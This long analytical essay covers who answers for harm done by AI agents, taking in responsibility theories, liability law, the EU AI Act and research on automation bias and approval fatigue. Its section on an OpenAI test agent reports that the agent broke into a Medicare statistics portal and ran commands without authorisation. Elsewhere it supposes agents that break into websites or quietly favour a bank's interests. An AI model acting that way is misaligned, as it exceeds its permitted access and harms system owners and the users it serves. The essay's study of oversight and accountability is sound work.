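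Kiener argues that a person who does not achieve the aim of an obligation still owes something. Someone who promised to take the children to the beach today and could not should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had a duty to avoid hitting people. He can no longer fulfil it for this child, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. His duty to answer to them is separate from any liability he may have. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but does not claim to have proved it.

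If the lorry drives itself, many people may meet both conditions. Kiener lists the software engineers, the testers, the officials who checked compliance, the designers who decided which warnings to display and the users. In the second insurance case, the bank deployed the agent and had a duty to look after the customer's payments, so it has to explain itself even if it tested everything. The provider probably has to as well. The customer also helped cause the harm by giving the instruction, but it is hard to see what obligation she could have had to anyone else to guard against it.

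The argument holds only if the bank caused the harm. Anyone who agrees with Champagne that a truly autonomous machine breaks the causal chain will deny that it did. For current agents the chain seems intact, since the policy was cancelled as a result of the bank's decision to run the agent on that account. A better objection is that a short reply does little for someone with £40,000 of damage. If a dozen parties are answerable, she may get a dozen short replies, each referring her to the next party. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many responsible people is the hard part.

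Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different things. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly concerned with who can deserve punishment, while Kiener is concerned with who has to explain and justify. Both can be right about the same case. Perhaps nobody deserves punishment for the cancelled policy, but the bank still owes the customer an explanation. Accountability in Bovens's sense depends on the explanation and a forum that can act on it, so a regulator can hold the bank to account without first finding someone to blame. A war crimes court cannot do this so easily, because a conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind.

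### A claimed impossibility theorem

Officials could accept all this and still hope to divide responsibility fairly among the people and systems involved. A 2026 preprint claims to prove that above a certain level of autonomy nobody can. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, model groups in which humans and AI agents influence one another, and lay down four axioms for sharing out responsibility for any type of outcome:

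- **Attributability.** Only those who made a causal difference to the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound.** Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could give the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they did.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one share is larger than some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to one.

The theorem applies to groups that contain a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent, such as a doctor whose corrections change what a diagnostic agent suggests next. Each agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is roughly how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any agent in the loop and *n* the number of humans and agents in it.

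The proof is short. Some outcomes depend on the loop alone, so by Attributability only its members can have a share of responsibility for them. According to a lemma in the paper, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the Foreseeability Bound, the members' shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than one, which contradicts Completeness. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

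For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. None of the paper's three worked examples crosses it. A hospital system scores 0.175, a trading system scores 0.621, and a system for drafting policy has no loop. The shares fall short only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.700, and then they add up to at most 0.9. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether real systems behave like it.

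A critic should reject the Foreseeability Bound. If a drunk driver has a one in ten thousand chance of killing someone on the way home, and does kill someone, the bound allows him at most one ten-thousandth of the responsibility. No division of responsibility could satisfy both the bound and Completeness in this case, even though it involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument that a fair division always exists below their threshold assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least one, which is false for rare accidents. Most people would say the driver is responsible because he knew the risk and had no good reason to take it, however small it was.

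The lemma also has a problem, at least as the main text sketches it. The argument shows that members of the loop have little information about the outcome, but this does not establish its conclusion that they cannot give that outcome a high probability. If a trading system makes a profit on 95 days in 100, someone who knows nothing about today's trades can still predict a profit with 95 per cent confidence.

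A regulator would also have trouble with how the model applies attributability. The model treats the arrangement of people and agents as fixed for the period it covers. A manager who connected the agents to each other before that period is outside the loop, and so gets no share of responsibility for its outcomes. The model can also assign shares to software, which officials say must never happen. In the hospital example, the loop contains one physician and two AI agents, and the physician's share cannot exceed 0.825, so at least 0.175 must go to the agents.

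Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that their impossibility result does not hold if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Regulators already treat a bank as a single body in this way. The theorem is still a useful warning against dividing responsibility into percentages. Two managers can each be fully answerable for the same transfer, just as two people who steal something together are each guilty of the whole theft.

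### The nearest human

If organisations feel that someone must be responsible and nobody obviously is, they may blame whoever was at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

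One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control when the speed sensors failed.

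The best-known case involving AI is less clear-cut. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that she had been looking at her phone.

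The board also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors.

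In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez does not fit Elish's idea perfectly, because she had real control. An attentive driver could probably have braked in time, and watching a phone instead of the road is a serious fault. The objection is that the criminal case ended with her, even though Uber's managers had decided that one person should sit alone for hours watching a car that nearly always drove properly. Attention predictably drifts in such a job. Vasquez can deserve some of the blame and still have taken much that belonged to others.

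Organisations that use agents could easily create more jobs like hers. A bank employee who watches hundreds of transfers an hour can freeze them but is very unlikely to do so at the right moment. Medsker and Virmani add workers the public never sees, such as content moderators and junior operators on short contracts. Companies that sell a system as autonomous often rely on these workers to correct it, and the workers may face liability when it fails. Utah's waiver for the named prescriber removes one possible crumple zone, but it also leaves one fewer person accountable.

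### Where complaints disappear

An organisation can also arrange its decision-making so that nobody is blamed. Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, calls such arrangements accountability sinks in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). The organisation hands a decision to a rule book or a computer system. The people who deal with the public cannot change the result, and those who could change it never hear the complaint.

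In one of his examples, 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. Airline staff followed the government's instructions and put the animals through an industrial shredder. Whoever wrote the rule had probably not imagined it being applied to live squirrels, and nobody in the process was responsible for noticing that the result was monstrous.

There need not be a responsibility gap here, since the people who wrote the rule and provided no way to query it may well be blameworthy, but the arrangement hides them. If the customer without home insurance calls the bank and hears that "the system made the decision", she has run into a sink. The clerk cannot reinstate the policy, and the team that gave the agent its permissions will not learn that anything went wrong, so the same thing can happen to the next customer. Sinks have legitimate uses, such as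 preventing a benefits officer who must follow a published rule from favouring friends. The harm comes from providing no appeal to someone with the power to make exceptions to the rule and to change it.

An AI agent is a more convincing accountability sink than a rule book because it can apologise, give reasons and keep a complainant talking. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard treats demands for answers as one way people locate responsibility. A demand that reaches only another piece of software does not identify a responsible person.

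### How people assign blame

Experiments give some idea of how people assign blame when a person and a machine both make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes to participants and asked how much blame each party deserved. Each car had a main driver, who steered, and a second driver, who could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

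In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver had made the error, human or machine. In other stories, both drivers were at fault because the main driver made an error and the second failed to correct it. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash was of this second kind. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers, and that legislators may need to set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts.

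In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as mock jurors. The participants judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient was suing. Each participant read a randomly assigned version of the case. In one, the radiologist had not used AI. In another, the AI had also missed the problem, and in a third, the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

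| The AI's part in the story | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse for overruling an AI that turned out to be right. Agreeing with an AI that turned out to be wrong gave little protection, since the differences between the first two rows were too small to rule out chance.

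A radiologist who ignores a correct warning has missed more evidence than one who never had a warning, so this finding need not reflect prejudice against doctors who trust their own judgement. Participants also sided with the patient less often when Bernstein and colleagues told them how often the AI's alarms were false. The share fell from 73 to 49 per cent in the brain bleed case, and by much less in the cancer case.

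Even reasonable jurors could give doctors a bad incentive. Cases reach court after a patient has been harmed, so juries see radiologists who wrongly overruled the AI but seldom the many who overruled it correctly. A radiologist who knows this may order another scan every time the software raises an alarm, whatever the image shows. A hospital's record of false alarms could partly protect its doctors if a court admits it as evidence.

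Both experiments used short written stories, and participants did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. The software in Bernstein and colleagues' study only gave advice. Their result probably extends to an agent that waits for approval, such as the commander's, but it offers little guidance for the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot, in which no physician approves the renewal beforehand and a jury would have to find someone else to blame.

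## The legal liability of organisations for what their agents do

A jury that hesitates to blame software can still order the company that used it to pay, because liability does not always require fault. A claimant can try to hold the organisation liable in four main ways. She can argue that the agent's statements and acts were the organisation's own, or that the organisation must pay for the agent's mistakes as an employer pays for those of its staff. She can also try to prove that the organisation was careless, or that the agent was a defective product. Judges and legislators developed these rules mostly for people and physical goods, and none fits software perfectly.

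### The agent's words and acts as the organisation's own

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Under the policy on another page of the website, passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

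In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

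To hold Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, Rivers had to find both that the chatbot's words were the airline's and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won on the second point.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is better known than its legal weight justifies. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada, represented by an employee, barely argued the interesting question. Hedley (2024), in a message to other academic lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. The chatbot also only gave information, and Moffatt made the booking.

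When software makes a deal, attribution is harder if the outcome depends on what a party knew. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the firm knew they rested on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2020. Most of the judges reasoned that the program had only followed its programmer's fixed rules, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, and he had not known of any mistake. With a language-model agent, no programmer decides in advance what price to quote. A court could still treat the agent's sale as the firm's, but it would need another way to establish what the firm knew.

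### Employer's liability without an employee

An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself took every care. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, decides how to organise it and can insure against mistakes more easily than the person harmed can. These justifications also apply when an organisation uses AI agents.

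Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to agents because it requires an employee to have committed a wrong. A clerk who pays the wrong person may have breached a duty of care, and the bank pays for that breach. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a breach for which the bank could be vicariously liable. A court could get round this by asking whether a clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. But agents make some mistakes that no clerk would make and avoid others that clerks make daily, so the comparison would often be awkward.

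Employers also escape liability when an employee acts for purely personal reasons. In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a grudge and not the company's business. The case is a poor analogy for a company to use when its agent "goes rogue", since an agent that breaks into a website to finish its research is more like an overzealous employee than a vengeful one.

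If courts do not extend this rule to software, people who have no contract with the organisation will lose the most. The bank's customer can rely on their contract, but a shopkeeper whose database the agent deletes would usually have to prove that the bank itself was careless.

### Carelessness, and the defence California has barred

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the organisation owed her a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The organisation may have been careless in choosing the agent, testing it, giving it permissions or monitoring it. The claimant does not have to prove what the agent knew or intended, which greatly helps her when the agent is software.

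Proving that an organisation was careless may be much harder, because few industries have settled what a reasonable company does before it deploys an agent, and other companies may hold much of the evidence. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They note that an agent may combine a model from one company with connecting software, plug-ins and further agents from others, and that another firm may control the logs needed to find where an error began.

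Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants there therefore cannot rely on Matthias's reasoning that a machine's independence releases its maker and operator from responsibility.

AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the harder version of the home insurance case, in which the agent told the insurer that the customer had moved house, a Californian bank could not argue that the agent acted autonomously. It could still argue that no reasonable bank would have foreseen the letter, which is much of the same argument in a form the law allows.

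The European Commission tried to make it easier for claimants to prove their cases. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI in Europe therefore depend on each country's rules.

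### The agent as a defective product

Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay if the claimant shows that its product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the EU's 1985 directive. The revised Product Liability Directive classes software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

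Several of its provisions suit AI agents well. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

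A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it is not obvious how much safety that is for an agent that is right 99 times in 100. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless the country has removed this defence. Providers of language models may well try this defence, because even the developers struggle to predict how the models will behave.

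The directive also covers only some kinds of loss. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of data that they do not use for work, but not for purely financial loss. The directive could therefore help a patient harmed by a prescription agent, alongside any malpractice claim, but not a bank customer who loses savings. The withdrawn directive, which was meant for claims based on fault, would have been more useful to the customer because it did not have this restriction.

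### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act regulates companies' conduct but does not give victims a right to damages. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties mainly between the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

The provider has to manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation and instructions, and build the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The provider must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, then monitor it and report serious incidents after sale. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system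 is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider. Either can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses does not include moving a customer's money between accounts, so most of these duties would probably not apply to the bank's agent even after the new dates.

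A deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A bank that connects a general-purpose agent to its lending software might become a provider without noticing. Jenkins and colleagues argue that the problem with agents is more a mismatch than a lack of rules, because the law assigns duties to fixed roles while a single agent's work may involve many companies and change with each new tool. A breach of the Act may also help a victim prove negligence in a national court, though each country decides how much weight to give it.

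### Tracing an £18,000 mistake

Suppose the bank's customer lets the agent pay her bills. A builder invoices her for £2,000, but the agent misreads the decimal point and pays £20,000. The bank had sent her a message showing the amount the evening before the payment, but she did not open it. The builder goes bankrupt before returning the extra £18,000. Payment regulations might give her a quicker refund, but the ordinary rules of liability lead to quite different results.

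| Route | What the customer must show | What she is likely to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The bank paid out money without her instruction | £18,000 |
| Employer's liability | An employee wronged her | Nothing for the software's mistake alone |
| Negligence | The bank took too little care | £13,500, or nothing if the bank was careful |
| Product liability | A defect caused injury or damage to property | Nothing, because she lost only money |

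Attribution gives her the most because the bank owes her the money in her account, and a payment she did not authorise does not reduce that debt. The result therefore depends on whose act the payment was. If the bank's terms say the agent acts for the customer, the bank will argue that she made the payment herself, and she could lose the whole £18,000 unless a court finds the term unfair.

In negligence, she would argue that the bank should have made the agent ask before paying ten times the usual amount. The £13,500 figure assumes that a court reduces her damages by a quarter because she ignored the message. If a clerk had made the same careless mistake, the bank could have been liable as the clerk's employer for the same amount, even if its own procedures were not at fault. Suing the provider would be difficult because English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss when the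 defendant had no contract or other close relationship with the claimant.

Suppose the bank refunds the full £18,000. Under their contract, the provider must compensate the bank for errors in the model, up to £6,000 a year. The provider therefore pays £6,000 and the bank bears the other £12,000. Without that term, the bank would bear the full £18,000. A contract might also require the bank to reimburse the provider if the customer sued the provider and won. None of these terms reduces what the customer can claim from the bank, because she did not agree to them, but they determine which company has a financial reason to fix the problem.

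If the same misreading affects 100 customers in a year, the losses total £1.8 million and the provider still pays £6,000, a third of 1 per cent. This is a poor arrangement on the argument from incentives, since only the provider can retrain the model. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms or do without the agent.

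### The agent in the Medicare portal

In a real case from Australia, OpenAI both developed and ran the agent, so there was no supply chain to complicate the question of liability. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

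OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the items retrieved, but gives no clear source.

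The tabled documents and the government's announcement show how slowly the news travelled.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff notice the email |
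| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

Apparently nobody knew for up to 54 days. OpenAI then kept the information to itself for about four weeks, and the government took another two weeks to make it public. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

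OpenAI answered most publicly for the breach on 6 October, before a parliamentary committee on AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Altman declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised and said it should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The committee could question Kwon and criticise OpenAI, but it could not fine the company.

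The government had to account for its own conduct too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach, he said investigators would ask why government systems had not detected it. The prime minister's department then carried out a review with several agencies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia therefore helped to examine an intrusion it had missed. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot judge how candid it was. The emails became public only because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested them.

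None of the four civil routes would achieve much here, though negligence looks more promising than the others. A court could probably attribute the agent's acts to OpenAI, but the damage seems to consist mainly of the cost of investigating and repairing an old website. Employer's liability faces its usual obstacle, and product liability would not fit a model that OpenAI had never put on the market. On negligence, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have prevented the breach simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have interfered with the test, which involved finding information online, but OpenAI could have restricted which sites the agent could reach and what it could send to them.

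Walsh wanted a prosecution. The relevant offence would be unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires intention and knowledge. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. An agent cannot legally intend or know anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the required intention and knowledge, but the company did not learn of the breach until August. It is much easier to attribute an agent's actions to a company in a refund claim, where the airline's state of mind hardly matters, than in a criminal case.

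By late November no legal penalty had followed. According to Head Topics, the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics also reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences and that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked about it. OpenAI has apologised and promised to notify victims immediately in future. It has also announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

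The larger consequences may fall on the industry. The government plans a bill, due in 2027, that would create a regulator with the power to impose large penalties and would require companies to report incidents promptly. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This is probably a sensible compromise when the victim may have no other way of finding out about an incident, although it lets some careless companies off lightly.

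The government is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes wording under which a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken "reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would no longer need to find a guilty mind behind the agent's act, and the trial would focus on whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, much as in a negligence claim. But the wording covers only developers, so a bank that gave another company's model far too much access would not commit the offence, even if that access made the harm possible.

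## When human approval amounts to human control

A company accused of taking too few precautions will often point to the person who approved what its agent did. That person is a physician in the first phase of Utah's pilot, a commander in the targeting case, and, at a software company, the developer who lets a coding agent run a command. Their approval protects other people only if they would have refused a bad proposal, and experiments suggest that people in this position often approve bad proposals.

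### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats were calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. An influential definition comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The paper argues that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause the outcome but does not control it in any sense that matters. It proposes two conditions that a system must meet, tracking and tracing.

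Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The test, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is what would have happened if the facts had been different. A weapon tracks the reason not to kill children if it would hold fire whenever children were at the target. A system can get the right result without tracking the right reasons. For example, one program told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

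The bank's agent that cancelled the home insurance failed this test. The customer had a strong reason to stay insured, and the agent would have cancelled the policy whether or not she had that reason.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

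On this definition, a commander who understands a weapon, and uses it only in conditions it can handle, may control it from a distance without anyone approving each attack. Control does not guarantee good behaviour, however. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is partly why a court could convict him.

The definition leaves open whose reasons the system should track. The bank's customer wants a high interest rate, while the bank may want her savings to stay in its accounts. An agent that quietly favoured the bank's accounts would track the bank's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must first settle which reasons are relevant, and that they may disagree about this on moral grounds.

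### What an approver needs

The two conditions apply to people and software together, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls a human-AI system. An agent may fail to account for a reason against an action, but the human-AI system still responds to that reason if the approver notices the problem and refuses. This requires several steps to succeed in sequence.

The approver needs information that looks different when the proposal is bad. If the agent wrongly clears a protected building for attack and the commander sees the same three ranked options as usual, paying closer attention will not help him. An approver also needs enough time to examine the information and the competence to understand it. They need the power to refuse, which a bank employee lacks if the payment goes out after ten minutes whatever she does. And refusing must not have such serious consequences for approvers that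 they approve against their own judgement.

An approver needs all five to stop a bad proposal, so small weaknesses compound. If she has each one nine times in ten, independently of the others, she will stop only about 59 bad proposals in 100.

The penalty for refusing is easy to overlook because nobody has to threaten the approver. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are bad. A conscientious reviewer catches half of the bad ones and mistakenly refuses one good proposal in twenty. She will refuse about 55 proposals, of which about 50 will have been good. A manager who counts her mistakes without weighing the harm she prevented will conclude that her refusals are nearly always wrong and slow everyone down. Her record will look even worse as the agent improves, because fewer of the proposals she refuses will be bad.

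The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act require that people overseeing high-risk systems be competent and have the power to override them. The duties do not expressly guarantee overseers enough time or protect those who refuse approval.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each one that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

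| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the drop may reflect help from the right ones. The AI was also fictional, and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A real tool that made fewer mistakes would do less harm overall, but its users might be even less likely to notice a mistake.

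Training people to use AI may not be enough to stop them from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the answers to three cases. That group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group with unaltered answers. The trial was small, but the physicians were free to ignore the AI and knew something about its weaknesses.

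Other medical studies found the same pattern of benefit and harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what the professionals managed alone. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons does not consistently help and sometimes increases their trust in wrong answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the models' suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Telling hospital staff to trust the software less therefore cannot solve the problem, because they would also lose some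 of the benefit when it is right.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

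Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time, but that figure includes cases where the recommendation agreed with them, which are common when there are only two possible answers. If the recommendations were wrong about half of the time, and few participants abandoned an answer that the recommendation confirmed, then participants gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

People's willingness to follow the AI varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after its recommendation, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The estimate for the most knowledgeable rests on few participants, since three-quarters of the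 sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The switching rates are also weaker evidence of who follows AI advice when they should not, because someone who switches after correct advice has used it well.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft. That seems fair for identifying an unfamiliar shape at a glance, but soldiers have training and know that people may die if they are wrong.

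In all of these experiments, people could examine the evidence themselves, whether it was a mammogram, a written case or an aircraft. Someone approving the twelfth step of an agent's work may see only a line of text describing it. If anything, then, the results overstate how well that person would perform. They also do not show whether someone watching an agent work would intervene before it caused harm.

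### Approving an agent's commands

More direct evidence comes from software development, most of it from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In its original default setting, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who have seen enough requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

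Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve even more of them.

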